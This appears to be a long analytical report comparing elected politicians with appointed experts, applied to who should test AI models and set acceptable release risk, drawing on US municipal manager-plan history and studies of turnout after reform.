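Tasks that mainly divide benefits among people are harder to assign. Suppose a politician has 12 units to share among three voters, who each expect about 4 from a challenger. The politician can win the support of two voters with a total of only 8 by giving the third nothing, and so can make less effort. A bureaucrat who shared equally would be better for voters who didn't yet know which of the three they would be. But one who shared arbitrarily might be worse, because the politician must please two of them. Alesina and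 Tabellini therefore reach no general answer for purely redistributive tasks. They mention evidence from India that an independent commission followed stated goals of fairness between states more closely than a political one did.

Alesina and Tabellini (2004) make a stronger argument for politicians in an earlier working paper, *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, which covers policies that harm people whom nobody can identify in advance. A new highway may benefit most of a region but hurt the owners of nearby property. Officials judged on the highway alone have no reason to compensate the owners, and lawmakers can't list every possible loser in the officials' instructions. A politician who needs the owners' votes can offer them something in return. In the published second part of this work, also titled *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2008) again prefer politicians where compensating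 losers matters.

This argument depends on whether the politician needs the losers' votes. In the highway model the politician has to please both groups of voters, while in the example with 12 units the third voter gets nothing. A council elected at large may not need the votes of people who live in the river flats.

Politicians also respond better when the public changes its mind, because a bureaucrat keeps working towards the goal the law sets. Alesina and Tabellini suggest that elected officials can set the goal and leave the means to experts. In Britain, for example, the government sets an inflation target and the Bank of England chooses interest rates to meet it.

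Politicians may not divide the work this way if they get to choose. Alesina and Tabellini argue that politicians tend to keep control of policies that bring in campaign contributions and to delegate risky ones so that someone else takes the blame. A legislature that hands AI safety to an agency may therefore be protecting itself more than the public.

### Disagreement, industry influence and irreversible harm

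The basic model of Maskin and Tirole assumes that all voters would agree on the right action if they knew enough. But two people who accept the same test results for an AI model can disagree about releasing it without either being mistaken, because one hopes for new medicines and the other cares more about avoiding a disaster. If the public has no common aim, an official can't share the public's aims, and q has no clear meaning.

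Maskin and Tirole do extend the model to a majority and a minority that want different things. Unelected officials do better in that version when the majority's choice is likely to hurt the minority badly. But someone still has to measure the majority's gains and the minority's losses on a single scale, the same difficulty as putting a price on typhoid in the sewer example.

Giving more authority to the better informed may also change who benefits. Bonomi (2026), in *The Division of Understanding*, models an electorate in which some workers understand policy better than others. Giving more weight to the votes of the workers who understand it better improves the quality of policy, but it also leads politicians to direct more spending to them, and the public as a whole can end up worse off.

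Industry influence is another reason to doubt a high value of q. If it lowered q for unelected officials from 0.8 to 0.55, their expected total would fall to 1.1, below the 1.2 from a direct vote. This could happen if developers paid for the body that judged their models, or if its staff hoped to work for them later. But Alesina and Tabellini argue that in countries with strong courts, politicians are often easier to capture than bureaucrats, because campaign contributions are legal and bribes are not.

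Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, show how lobbying can weaken a rule even when the agency is honest. In their model, the strictness of the final rule equals the strictness the agency wants minus an amount that reflects lobbying pressure. If a legislature wants a strictness of 10 and lobbying pressure subtracts 3, an agency that agrees with the legislature will produce a rule with a strictness of 7, so the legislature should appoint an agency that wants 13. If the pressure is greater than the strictness the agency wants, the agency gives in beforehand and the industry never has to lobby, so an absence of visible lobbying is poor evidence that an agency is independent.

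Officials can also have some influence without having the final say. In *The Unelected Hand?*, Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari (2024) model politicians and bureaucrats who may each be honest or serve special interests, and vary how often the bureaucrat can override the politician. When the bureaucrat is stronger, the politician has less reason to pander, because staying in office brings less power over policy. But a dishonest bureaucrat can then do more damage. In some cases voters do best when the bureaucrat has a moderate amount of influence, which suggests that a technical body might be more useful if it could delay an AI release than if it had complete control over it.

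The possibility of irreversible harm matters even more. In Maskin and Tirole's model, every mistake does the same amount of harm and the second decision always takes place. Suppose an AI model has a 60% chance of being too dangerous to release, and the public wants to hold it back. A pandering official holds it back, which is a mistake 40% of the time. An unelected official with a q of 0.8 makes half as many mistakes, but releases a dangerous model 12% of the time and holds back a safe one 8% of the time.

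If a wrongful release does h times as much harm as a wrongful delay, the expected loss is 0.4 with the pandering official and 0.12h + 0.08 with the unelected one. The pandering official does better once h is above about 2.7, and for a catastrophe h could be far higher. But if the model has a 60% chance of being safe and the public wants it released, the pandering official releases a dangerous model 40% of the time, compared with 8% for the unelected one. So when a mistake can't be undone, it matters a great deal whether the public or the officials are more cautious.

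Some proposals for AI address this problem by requiring a decision before harm can occur. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers get a regulator's permission before training any model that would use more than a set amount of computing power. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that reacting afterwards may be too late, and that each frontier model should need government approval before release.

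### Testing a model and choosing how much risk to accept

Together, these models suggest separating the testing of an AI model from the decision about how much risk to accept in releasing it. There are good reasons to give testing to appointed experts, since it is difficult, the testers' ability matters a great deal, and other specialists can check much of the work. Accepting a given level of risk may benefit some people at the expense of others, so elected officials have a better claim to make that choice, though they will not necessarily make it well.

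Under this division, a legislature could set a safety threshold and a technical body could judge whether each model met it, much as the Bank of England pursues the government's inflation target. The public can see whether inflation is on target, but could not as easily see whether the body was enforcing the safety threshold. Suppose the legislature allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe for each release. A body that kept to this limit would get through twenty releases without a catastrophe 99.8% of the time. One that allowed ten times the risk would still do so 98% of the time, so voters could learn almost nothing from a clean record about whether the body was keeping to the limit.

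Voters would need some other way to find out. Maskin and Tirole recommend independent evaluators who report on officials without sharing their power, and suggest that the evaluators be unelected, since elected ones might also pander. For AI, such evaluators could repeat a sample of the tests and check whether the technical body applied the threshold correctly. They would need access to results too dangerous to publish.

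Even then, the legislature couldn't just set the threshold and leave the rest to the experts. The testers might estimate that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The model would pass on the lower estimate and fail on the higher one. Choosing which estimate to use is another decision about how much risk to accept, so the legislature would have to say in advance how the experts should treat their own uncertainty.

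## Archival studies of who backed the manager plan and who lost by it

In Maskin and Tirole's model, unelected officials serve the public well only if they are likely to share its aims. That depends partly on who chooses them. From the 1960s, American historians went through membership lists, newspapers and election returns to find out who had campaigned for the new city charters and who lost seats under them.

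### Pittsburgh's reformers and the people they replaced

The best-known of these studies is the historian Samuel Hays's *The Politics of Reform in Municipal Government in the Progressive Era* (1964). Ethington (1993), in *Urban Constituencies, Regimes, and Policy Innovation in the Progressive Era*, ranks it among the most widely cited essays in American historiography. Hays objected that scholars had treated the reformers' account of themselves as a description of what they did. In the oldest version of this history, an angry public threw out corrupt bosses. Richard Hofstadter and other historians of the 1950s credited the middle class instead, but they hadn't checked whether the reformers' opponents were middle class too. A study of 300 politicians in Iowa found that progressive Republicans and their conservative rivals had much the same backgrounds, except that the progressives were slightly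 younger and had less political experience.

Hays therefore compared the two sides in Pittsburgh. He compiled biographies of the 745 members of the city's main reform organisations, the Civic Club and the Voters' League, from city directories, social registers, lists of company directors and newspaper clippings. About 65% appeared in upper-class directories that listed only 2% of the city's families. Bankers and corporation officials, or their wives, made up 52% of the members, including the presidents of fourteen large banks and officials of Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and Heinz. The other 48% were professionals such as doctors, engineers and teachers. Most members had risen through fortunes made since 1870 in steel, electrical equipment and other new industries, and few came from old families defending a position they were losing.

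The reformers wanted to replace the 387 people who sat on Pittsburgh's council and ward school boards just before the reforms of 1911. Of these officials, 67% were small businessmen (such as grocers and saloonkeepers), clerks or manual workers, and only 24% had the managerial, banking or professional jobs typical of the reform groups.

In 1911 the state legislature replaced the city's 27 ward councilmen with a council of nine, representing the whole city, and put one board of fifteen in charge of the schools. Six of the nine councilmen were prominent businessmen, two were doctors and one was a union official. The school board had ten businessmen, a doctor, three women active in upper-class charities and another union official. Neither body included any small shopkeepers or clerks.

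Hays attributes this to the move from ward to citywide representation, but his figures can't show that, because the governor appointed the first nine councillors and judges chose the school board. Pittsburgh's voters might have chosen differently. Cutting the number of seats from 387 to 24 would also have made it harder for a neighbourhood grocer to win one under any system. Pittsburgh also kept its mayor and did not adopt the manager plan. Hays does show that the reformers and the people they displaced came from different classes, and that in this case the reformers' class took over without a public vote on either change.

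His evidence about what reformers wanted is stronger, because some of them said it openly. The Voters' League told Pittsburgh in 1911 that a man's occupation was a good guide to his fitness for a school board. It said that labourers lacked the education, and that shopkeepers, clerks and many tradesmen couldn't run a school system "no matter how honest" they were. At the National Municipal League's convention in 1907, a retired admiral from Newport, Rhode Island, argued that someone who paid $5,000 in taxes should be assured of representation on the body that spent the money. A leader in Galveston opposed letting voters overturn city ordinances, and gave as one reason the large number of Black dockworkers and unskilled white labourers in the city.

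Reformers also complained, with more reason, that cities seldom redrew their wards as people moved. Declining central districts kept their seats, while growing districts, often richer ones, had too few. But cities could have fixed this by redrawing the wards.

Hays also explains corruption by asking who had formal power. Most city voters were workers or immigrants, and ward elections gave them real influence. During strikes in the 1870s, for example, city officials often refused to let the police protect strikebreakers. Companies that wanted a streetcar franchise or a lower tax assessment bribed the people who could grant it. Bribery was expensive and unreliable, so around 1900 business leaders began to seek direct control instead. In Hays's view they usually got it, and then "dominated municipal affairs for two decades". The reforms concentrated power in fewer hands, although the reformers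 spoke of giving it back to the people.

Business reformers did not always win control of the governments they designed. In Des Moines, Iowa, the Commercial Club drew up a plan for commission government and campaigned for it through a committee of 300, mostly business and professional men. The plan narrowly won a public vote in June 1907, with richer wards strongly in favour and poorer ones against. The committee then picked a "businessman's ticket" for the five new seats. Organised labour, led by the mineworkers, put up its own candidates, and one of them, a deputy sheriff and union member, came second in a primary with more than twenty candidates. This alarmed the reformers, who promised an eight-hour day on the eve of the final vote. On 30 March 1908, voters elected opponents of the plan to all five seats.

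The same election rule that could shut workers out had earlier shut out the businessmen, so historians can't judge its effect from minutes and speeches, which show only what the reformers intended. They need election returns to tell whether the reformers got the result they wanted.

### Dayton's manufacturers and its Socialists

Business groups were as prominent in the campaigns for city managers as in those for commissions. Hays cites a study of 32 manager cities in Oklahoma, which found that the chamber of commerce or a committee dominated by businessmen had started the campaign in 29 of them. He also relied on the historian James Weinstein's *Organized Business and the City Commission and Manager Movements* (1962), which found that chambers of commerce backed both plans across the country. Hays thought Weinstein's evidence "almost irrefutable". Dayton became the standard example of a manager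 campaign backed by business.

Sharts (1922), in *Biography Of Dayton (Ohio)*, describes both political parties in the city before its reform as arms of rival utility companies. Joseph Sharts was a local Socialist who edited a party newspaper and ran three times for governor of Ohio. The Democratic boss, E. W. Hanley, was secretary and treasurer of a natural gas company. The Republican boss, Dr Joseph Lowes, was president of the electric light company and sided with the makers of artificial gas. According to *Biography of Dayton*, the two camps fought over city hall at every election, and the street-lighting contract was the largest prize. When a second electric company asked for a franchise in 1906, the council agreed only after a noisy public meeting, and made the company promise not to merge with a competitor for five years. The two electric companies merged in 1911, when the five years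 ended.

Sharts had a strong motive to portray both parties as tools of capital, but the utility connections are specific. They don't fit well with Hays's claim that businessmen lacked a way into city government, since some businessmen already ran Dayton's. The new charter may have moved power from utility owners to manufacturers, as well as taking it from the working-class wards.

The leading manufacturer was John H. Patterson, head of the National Cash Register Company. Hays names him as the main figure in Dayton's reform and the funder of its research bureau, founded in 1912. That September, Ohio's voters approved a home-rule amendment that let cities write their own charters. According to Marcosson (1914), Patterson served that year on a Chamber of Commerce committee that was working on a new charter for Dayton. A Dayton civic association reprinted Marcosson's admiring article, which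 first appeared in *Collier's* magazine.

In March 1913, a flood covered much of the city. Patterson turned his factory into a relief station that built boats and fed and housed survivors. This made him the city's hero only weeks after a federal jury had convicted him of breaking antitrust law, and the old government had little chance against him. On 12 August, voters approved the manager charter, with about 60% in favour according to the Springfield News-Sun. Patterson's side had the money and the organisation, but unlike Pittsburgh's reformers, it also had to win a public vote.

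Upson (1913), in *The City-Manager Plan of Government for Dayton*, advertised the manager as a "controlled executive". The whole city elected the five commissioners who were to control him. Under the old ward system, the city's Socialists had been able to win seats. According to *Socialist Municipal Administrations* (2013), Dayton was one of at least 25 Ohio municipalities that elected Socialists to local office in 1911. Weinstein found that after the charter, the Socialist vote in Dayton rose from about a quarter of the total to 44% in 1917, but the party won no seats on the commission.

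The Socialists were in nearly the same position as the group in the earlier example, which had 40% of the vote and lost every seat under at-large voting. The voting system shut them out, and the manager had no part in it. The commissioners served staggered four-year terms, so the city filled either two or three seats at a time. Under proportional representation, any group with just over a quarter of the votes is sure of one seat when three are filled, so 44% would have given the Socialists one. If the city had filled all five seats at once, the threshold would have been just over a sixth, and they would have won two. Patterson's allies could still have had their manager, with a Socialist minority on the commission to question him.

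The reformers may not have chosen at-large elections to keep the Socialists out, even though the campaign for the charter began soon after the Socialists' gains of 1911. A small board elected citywide had been a standard part of reform charters for a decade, including in places with no Socialists to fear. It was also a risky way to exclude a party that was growing so fast, since a few more percentage points of the vote in 1917 could have given the Socialists every seat on the ballot.

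Dayton's choice mattered elsewhere because other cities borrowed its charter, some of them word for word, as Upson (1915) reported with some pride in *Comment on the Dayton Charter*.

### How reformers stayed in office in the Southwest

*Morning Glories* (1997), by the political scientist Amy Bridges, studies the large cities of the American Southwest, where reformers lasted. The title comes from a Tammany Hall politician who called reformers "mornin' glories" because they looked lovely early in the day and soon withered. Trounstine's *Challenging the Machine-Reform Dichotomy* draws on Bridges's book, newspapers, interviews and election records to explain how reformers held on to power in Austin, Dallas, San Antonio and San Jose.

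Texas had a poll tax, and in Austin only 37% of adults over 21 had the right to vote in 1933. Austin had adopted its manager charter in 1924 by twenty votes out of 4,906. Five of the city's seven wards voted against the charter, while the two wealthy ones backed it by three to one. San Antonio let only property owners vote on city bonds until 1969, and on taxes until 1975.

San Jose, California, held its elections in late winter and early spring. According to one source from 1939, the area had about 3,000 permanent farm workers and as many as 40,000 at harvest time, so most harvest workers were elsewhere on election day. Trounstine thinks this probably helped the reformers, since working-class residents were the loudest opponents of the reformers' charters. The timing doesn't show that anyone picked the dates for that purpose.

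The reformers could also choose new voters by moving the city limits, which could weaken a poor community's influence by leaving it out or by adding other people to the city. San Jose made 1,419 annexations by 1969, most of them suburban land. It built its sewage plant beside Alviso, a poor farming community, but left Alviso outside the city until the late 1960s, when Alviso tried to annex the plant. San Antonio doubled in size during the 1940s by reaching past older Mexican American neighbourhoods to annex new land. In 1976 the US Justice Department objected to the city's annexations under the Voting Rights Act, on the grounds that they diluted the growing Mexican American vote.

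Newspapers also helped the reformers. San Jose's reformers failed in 1896 partly because the local papers criticised their plan. Reform leaders later bought two of the three papers, and the family that owned those two bought the third in 1942. Two years later the reformers began a long run of victories.

| City | Period | Seats won by the dominant reform group |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 1931–1969 | 86% of 182 |
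| San Antonio | 1955–1971 | 95% of 88 |
| San Jose | 1944–1967 | 72 of 75 |

Many middle-class residents of these cities probably liked what the dominant party did, which may explain why it won so often, but its record on public works is harder to defend. In San Jose, a creek flooded the mostly Latino Mayfair district in 1952, 1955, 1958 and 1962. The water district applied to protect the area only in 1979, the year the dominant coalition collapsed. In San Antonio, reformers promised Latino leaders drainage in return for their support in bond elections. The bonds passed and the city set the money aside, but it never built the drains. The voters who wanted them had no council member of their own who could ask what had happened to the money.

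### What machines did with the same power

These histories are a weaker case against reform than they seem, because the alternative was machine rule, which also kept people out. Trounstine argues that reformers and machines both did so because any coalition that expects to face the voters again wants to make the result more certain, and uses the methods available to it. Reformers changed the legal rules, while machines relied more on city jobs, selective enforcement of the law and fraud. In about 30% of the largest American cities, one side or the other removed effective competition for several terms.

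Chicago's machine controlled both the mayor's office and the council from 1931 to 1979, longer than any of the three reform groups in the table. An independent candidate needed at least 60,000 signatures to get on the ballot, while the established parties needed 2,000 to 4,000. A machine-controlled board decided which signatures counted. By Trounstine's figures, Black residents were 40% of the population in 1970 and held 20% of city jobs. Chicago had wards, but the machine drew them so that its own white candidates could represent districts with Black and Latino majorities.

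Machines didn't always want more voters either. The political scientist Steven Erie pointed out in *Rainbow's End* (1988) that a machine has a limited number of jobs and favours to give away, and each new group of voters wants a share. Once secure, a machine may prefer a smaller electorate, and some machine leaders in New York and Pennsylvania supported restrictions on voting. This undercuts the idea that bosses naturally took in every new immigrant group. A ward system therefore guaranteed less than its defenders claimed, though the losses in San Jose and Dayton still count.

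Another reply to Hays is that reform sometimes had wide support and paid for things that workers used. Kenneth Finegold found that progressive candidates for mayor in New York, Cleveland and Chicago drew votes from both the upper class and the working class. Ethington thinks this undermines Hays's argument, but grants that Finegold did not test it on charter reform. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a worker could support a reforming mayor and still vote to keep the wards, as many of Des Moines's poorer voters might have done if offered the choice.

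In *The Cultural Promises of the State*, Amsterdam shows that business leaders also lobbied city governments during the 1920s for a large increase in social spending, including on public schools. They hoped it would produce a stable and contented workforce. In Philadelphia they succeeded by allying with the old Republican machine. Working families gained schools and parks, though they had little say in what the city built first.

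All this evidence comes from cities that attracted attention. Trounstine chose cities where one group had long held power, because the aim was to explain how such groups keep it, and Dayton is famous partly because its case is so stark. Historians can read a campaign committee's letters, count the seats before and after a charter, and follow one neighbourhood's drains through thirty years of council business, but they can't tell from this how much a typical city changed when it hired a manager. Hays notes that the plan spread mainly in smaller cities, where business leaders were already better organised, so businessmen might have run some manager cities under any charter. Estimating the average effect requires comparing many cities, including ones that attracted little attention.

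### Cleveland and Cincinnati

Two large Ohio cities tried the manager plan with the single transferable vote instead of the winner-take-all elections that kept Dayton's Socialists out. Under this form of proportional representation, voters rank the candidates, and a vote can pass to the voter's next choice if the first has no chance of winning or has more votes than needed.

Cleveland held five elections under this system between 1923 and 1931. Four large districts, which together elected 25 council members, replaced the city's 33 small wards, according to Case Western Reserve University's *City Manager Plan*. Each district had five to seven seats, so a group needed between an eighth and a sixth of the district's votes to be sure of winning one. At the time, Cleveland was the largest and most diverse American city to have adopted such a system.

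The parties remained involved in city government under the new rules. The Republican and Democratic leaders reportedly agreed on the first manager, William Hopkins, before the council voted, and divided the city's jobs between them. A more representative council also did not necessarily mean a manager with broader sympathies. A manager doesn't have to win the next election in the poorer wards, and Hopkins, whom Hays quotes, said it was "undoubtedly easier" for a manager than for a mayor to follow the city's business interests.

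The council dismissed Cleveland's manager in January 1930. Opponents of the plan had forced public votes on repeal in 1927, 1928 and 1929, and lost each time. In November 1931 they won, and the city went back to an elected mayor and a council elected by wards. The delegation to a manager was therefore reversible at two levels: a council majority could replace him within weeks, and voters could repeal the plan, though that took them four attempts. The repeal also ended proportional representation, so we can't tell from the result whether voters objected to the manager, to the way they elected the council, or to the state of the city two years into the Depression.

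Cincinnati's history separates the two questions. In 1925, after decades of Republican machine rule, the city elected a council of nine by proportional representation, and that council hired a manager. The whole city voted together, as in Dayton, but with nine seats filled proportionally, any group with just over 10% of the vote was sure to win one. Black candidates won council seats from the 1930s, although Black voters were a minority.

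Cincinnati kept the manager plan, but in 1957, after several failed attempts, opponents of proportional representation persuaded voters to repeal it. Part of their campaign played on white voters' fear that Theodore Berry, a Black lawyer who was then vice mayor, would become mayor. The council still had nine seats elected citywide, but they now went to the nine candidates with the most votes, and Berry lost his seat that November.

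Cincinnati's manager had the same legal powers after 1957 as before, but not all the same residents could expect to have someone on the council that hired and dismissed him. In both cities, voters used their power to undo a decision about how they were governed. In Cincinnati, though, the majority used it to repeal the rule that had protected a minority's share in supervising the manager.

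## Statistical studies of voter turnout after reform

Dayton's Socialists kept voting after 1913 even though they no longer won seats. In other cities with new charters, some residents may have stopped voting. Historians have long believed that they did, mostly from evidence on a few cities at a time. Political scientists have since compared turnout across hundreds of cities, including many that historians had little reason to write about.

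The broadest comparison is *When Progressives Took Power*, by Carreri, Payson and Thompson (2023). They collected the dates on which American cities adopted commission government or the manager plan, and matched them with census records, city budgets and election returns from 1900 to 1940. Their main sample has 455 cities, of which 186 adopted one of these reforms in that period, most of them between 1910 and 1920. Their turnout analysis includes up to 1,649 cities. Their estimates combine the two forms of government. A journal has accepted a later version, which Thompson lists under the subtitle *The Limited Economic Effects of Municipal Reform in US Cities*.

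### How to estimate the effect of a reform

Turnout fell in much of the United States in the early twentieth century, whether or not cities adopted new charters, so simply comparing turnout before and after a reform would be misleading. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by subtracting the change in cities that didn't reform from the change in cities that did.

The invented figures below give the percentage of eligible voters who voted in three elections. The reforming cities changed their charters between the second and third elections.

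| | First election | Second election | Third election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reforming cities | 64 | 60 | 54 |
| City A, never reformed | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| City B, never reformed | 64 | 59 | 54 |
| Simple average of A and B | 64 | 61 | 58 |
| One-quarter A, three-quarters B | 64 | 60 | 56 |

Turnout in the reforming cities drops by 6 points after the reform. The simple average of A and B drops by 3 points over the same period, so the difference-in-differences estimate is a loss of 3 points.

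That estimate is right only if the reforming cities would have lost 3 points without the reform. There is some reason to doubt this, because turnout in those cities was already falling faster than the average of A and B. Turnout was falling faster in B than in A, so B should count for more. With three-quarters of the weight on B, the weighted average matches turnout in the reforming cities exactly in the first two elections. It then falls by 4 points, which reduces the estimated effect of the reform to 2 points.

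Carreri and colleagues reweighted their never-reformed cities in much the same way. Their method, entropy balancing, makes the average past of the comparison cities match that of the reforming cities while keeping the weights as even as possible. They also excluded cities that had reformed earlier from the comparison group. If turnout in a city that reformed in 1913 was still falling in 1921, using that city as a benchmark for one that reformed in 1920 would understate the later city's decline.

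Even if cities matched perfectly on past turnout, something else could have changed at the time of the reform. Reformed cities were especially common in the South and Southwest, and never-reformed ones in the Northeast and Midwest. States set most of the rules on who could vote, and some changed them in these years. California, for example, gave women the vote in 1911, when many cities were writing new charters. Women at first voted less regularly than men, so turnout as a share of eligible voters would probably have fallen there under any form of city government. Because the study compared cities across the country, not just within each state, its estimates may still reflect some of these differences.

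### Votes for president and Congress

After a city reformed, turnout fell by 2.0 percentage points in congressional elections and 2.2 points in presidential ones. About half of eligible people voted, so roughly one voter in 25 stayed home. The drop appeared in the first election after the reform and grew over time. Without reweighting, the estimates would have been about 3.4 and 3.3 points, so at least a third of the apparent effect came from trends that began before the reforms.

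These figures measure turnout in national elections, not city elections. They cover the whole county around each city because Carreri and colleagues had no turnout data for smaller areas. Suppose a city has half of its county's eligible voters. If turnout falls by 4 points in the city and stays the same outside it, county turnout falls by only 2. The drop inside reformed cities could therefore be larger than the estimates.

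Counties with several cities cause a different problem. In 62% of the observations, a city shared its county with at least one other city in the sample, so a small town that hired a manager might be assigned the turnout of a big city in the same county. A repeat of the analysis used only cities that were alone in their county.

| Change in turnout after reform, in percentage points | Congressional elections | Presidential elections |
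|---|---|---|
| All cities, without reweighting | −3.4 | −3.3 |
| All cities, reweighted | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| Cities in the 455-city sample, reweighted | −1.9 | −3.1 |
| Cities alone in their county, reweighted | −1.2 | −0.2 |

Neither estimate in the last row differs reliably from zero. Carreri and colleagues call these results "qualitatively similar" to the main ones, which overstates the similarity for presidential elections. The smaller sample makes the estimates less precise, and a lone city in a farming county may have too few voters to change the county's total. But the margin of error for presidential elections barely includes a 2-point drop. The studies provide reasonable evidence that turnout fell, but much weaker evidence of the size of the drop.

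One likely reason a new city charter would reduce votes for president is that a machine used its city workers to bring out voters for the whole party ticket, and had fewer workers to send once it lost control of city jobs. Moving city elections to another date could also have reduced the November vote, because some people had come mainly to vote for a mayor or an alderman. The county figures can't show whether turnout in the city elections themselves fell much further or held up.

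### Earnings, growth and spending

If reform reduced poorer residents' influence, it might also have lowered their earnings. Carreri and colleagues found only small changes. Black men's earnings fell by 1.5%, and the gap between white and Black earnings widened by about 4% of its usual size. Earnings fell by 0.7% for men outside business occupations and rose by 0.6% for managers, officials and proprietors. The gap between immigrants and natives showed no statistically significant change. Without reweighting, the estimated increase in that gap would have been twice as large and would have appeared significant.

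The earnings figures are predictions based on men's occupation, age and region, because the census didn't ask about wages until 1940. A Black clerk's predicted earnings would fall if a reformed city moved him into a labouring job, but not if it cut his pay and kept him as a clerk. The study could therefore have missed some ways a city government can make people poorer.

Average earnings, population and employment did not grow detectably faster in reformed cities. The population estimate is imprecise, however, and is consistent with anything from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 9%.

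Budgets were available for 136 of the cities, all of which had at least 30,000 people when the records began. Total spending rose by about 2% after a reform, within the margin of error, and spending on schools, police, sanitation and the other services examined did not change significantly. Sahn (2023), in *Reform Reconsidered*, likewise found no change in cities' overall revenues and expenses, though capital spending rose.

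Reformers had promised to save money, but the estimates make a fall of more than about 1% in total spending unlikely. A reformed city could still have got more for its money by paying less for each mile of pipe and laying more of it.

Unchanged totals are also consistent with the complaints from San Antonio and San Jose, where poor districts waited decades for drains. A council can spend as much on sewers as before but build them all on Hillside. Carreri and colleagues couldn't see where in a city the money went, so their results are evidence against large average losses for poor residents, but not against neglect of particular districts.

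### Turnout in city elections

Studies that count votes in city elections mostly use much more recent elections. For *Municipal Institutions and Voter Turnout in Local Elections*, Hajnal and Lewis (2003) sent a questionnaire to every city clerk in California in late 2000 and received usable turnout figures from 350. On average, turnout was 48% of registered voters in the latest council election and 44% in the latest mayoral election, or only 32% and 28% of all adults.

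Hajnal and Lewis then used regression, which estimates how turnout varies with one feature of a city when the other measured features stay the same. Turnout in cities with a mayor-council government was 8.1 percentage points higher among registered voters, and 6.4 points higher among adults, than in cities with managers. When city elections fell on a different day from major state and national ones, the estimated gap among registered voters was about 16 points.

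These differences are large but depend on very few cities. Managers ran 97% of the cities in the sample, which leaves about ten for comparison. The margin of error on the 8.1-point estimate is roughly 9 points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to about twice as large. Those cities might also have kept their mayors because their residents already took a strong interest in local politics.

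This kind of comparison can easily mislead. In the same study, adult turnout was 13 points lower in cities that elected their councils by district, but Hajnal and Lewis doubt that districts discourage voting. They suspect that cities with a history of excluding minorities, which had lowered turnout, were more likely to adopt districts as a remedy.

Large cities offer a better mix of institutions to compare, because many still have strong mayors and party labels. Holbrook and Weinschenk (2013) cite Neal Caren's 2007 study of 332 mayoral elections over 25 years, which found that turnout averaged 27% across 38 large American cities. Caren linked the progressive reforms to lower turnout, especially in the most competitive elections, and found that the makeup of a city's population explained little. One plausible reason is that party organisations do most to bring out their supporters when a race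 is close. But large cities seldom change their form of government, so Caren was mainly comparing different cities, and cities such as New York and Dallas differ in many ways besides their charters.

An elected mayor and party labels are not enough to bring out most voters. In *Declining Turnout in Big-City Elections*, Hopkins (2021) reports that only 27% of Philadelphia's registered voters turned out in November 2019, when the city re-elected its mayor with no presidential or congressional race on the ballot.

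### The effect of election dates

In California, the date of a city election made far more difference to turnout than the form of government. Turnout among registered voters was 36 percentage points higher in city elections held on the same day as a presidential election than in those held on their own day. The difference was 26 points for midterm congressional elections and 25 for presidential primaries. Dates alone accounted for about half of the variation in turnout between cities.

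A study that ignores election dates can wrongly blame the manager plan for low turnout. Suppose turnout is 25% in every city that votes separately and 55% in every city that votes on a national election day, whether a manager or a mayor runs the city. If eight of ten manager cities vote separately, their average turnout is 31%. If four of ten mayor cities vote separately, their average is 43%. Turnout is 12 points lower in the manager cities, even though managers have no effect on it in this example.

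Hajnal and Lewis controlled for election dates, but they observed each city only once. A stronger test would follow cities before and after they change their dates. More than 40% of the California cities had recently done so, most of them moving to a statewide election day, usually to save money. Kogan (2022) reports in *Who Votes* that considerable research also shows that moving local elections to national election days generally doubles turnout.

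In a 2014 book, Sarah Anzia found that parties and factions chose election dates for political advantage during the country's first century, before reformers did the same. Illinois Policy (2025), a think tank critical of Chicago's election dates, cites the book. Anzia also compared American school districts and found that those voting on separate dates paid experienced teachers over 3% more than those voting with national elections. Teachers vote dependably, so they gain when fewer other people vote.

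The pay difference, however, is indirect evidence of who voted, because it reflects what the elected boards later did. Districts that chose separate dates may also have differed in other ways, such as having stronger teachers' unions to begin with.

### Which changes kept voters away

The reform package included a less powerful elected office, ballots without party labels, separate election dates and stricter voter registration, and any of these could have reduced turnout. Which of them did matters for AI safety because a legislature can give decisions to appointed experts without changing how people register or when they vote. It would risk losing voters only if appointing experts itself helped reduce turnout.

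The evidence is strongest for election dates, at least in city elections. But separate dates can't fully explain the national results, because elections for president and Congress stayed in November.

Stricter registration fits the national results better, since people who aren't registered can't vote for president either. Carreri and colleagues suggest registration and literacy requirements as a possible explanation, but they didn't have data on when cities or states introduced them. A state rule would also have applied to neighbouring cities that never reformed, so comparing reformed cities with them would have hidden its effect.

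The effect of party labels is harder to assess. By 1940, 76% of the reformed cities in the census sample had nonpartisan ballots, but the study lacks dates for most of these changes. Closer research on the thirty largest reformed cities showed that progressives generally took power and changed the charter, the ballots and the council elections at about the same time. There were only four clear exceptions, including Toledo, which had two progressive mayors decades before it adopted the manager plan. This pattern supports treating the reforms as a package, but it also means that these data can't be used to separate their effects. Data from California can't isolate the effect of party labels either, because state law requires nonpartisan ballots in all city elections. Caren's sample included cities with and without party labels, but other differences between those cities could account for the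 result.

On the weaker elected office, Hajnal and Lewis argue that people vote more when more depends on the result. Turnout was about 1 point higher for each additional service, such as police or libraries, that a city's own staff provided, and about 4 points higher when voters had a citizens' initiative to decide. But city employees also vote and have an obvious interest in who runs the city, which could explain the result for services even if other residents behaved no differently.

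Hajnal and Lewis did not find higher turnout in Californian cities where mayors could veto council decisions or draw up the budget. Turnout should be higher in those cities if the power of the office draws people to the polls, but this is a weak test because very few mayors in the state had either power. The manager's own effect on turnout could be anything from nothing to several percentage points.

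### Turnout as a measure of public control

A fall in turnout is only a rough sign that voters have lost control. Higher turnout would not have won Dayton's Socialists a seat if the extra votes had split the same way as the rest.

High turnout can also be misleading. A political machine that paid for votes or stuffed ballot boxes raised the official count without giving voters any more control. Some counties in Carreri and colleagues' data recorded turnout of about 99%, which suggests either fraud or a bad estimate of the number of eligible voters. If reform eliminated some false ballots, part of the measured decline in turnout would be an improvement.

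It also matters who stops voting. Suppose 5,000 people vote in a county, 1,000 of them from one immigrant district, and turnout then falls by 200. If the loss is spread evenly, the district still casts 20% of the votes. If all 200 come from that district, its share falls to under 17%, which could decide a close election. Carreri and colleagues had only county totals, and say they can't be certain whether workers and minorities accounted for more than their share of the decline.

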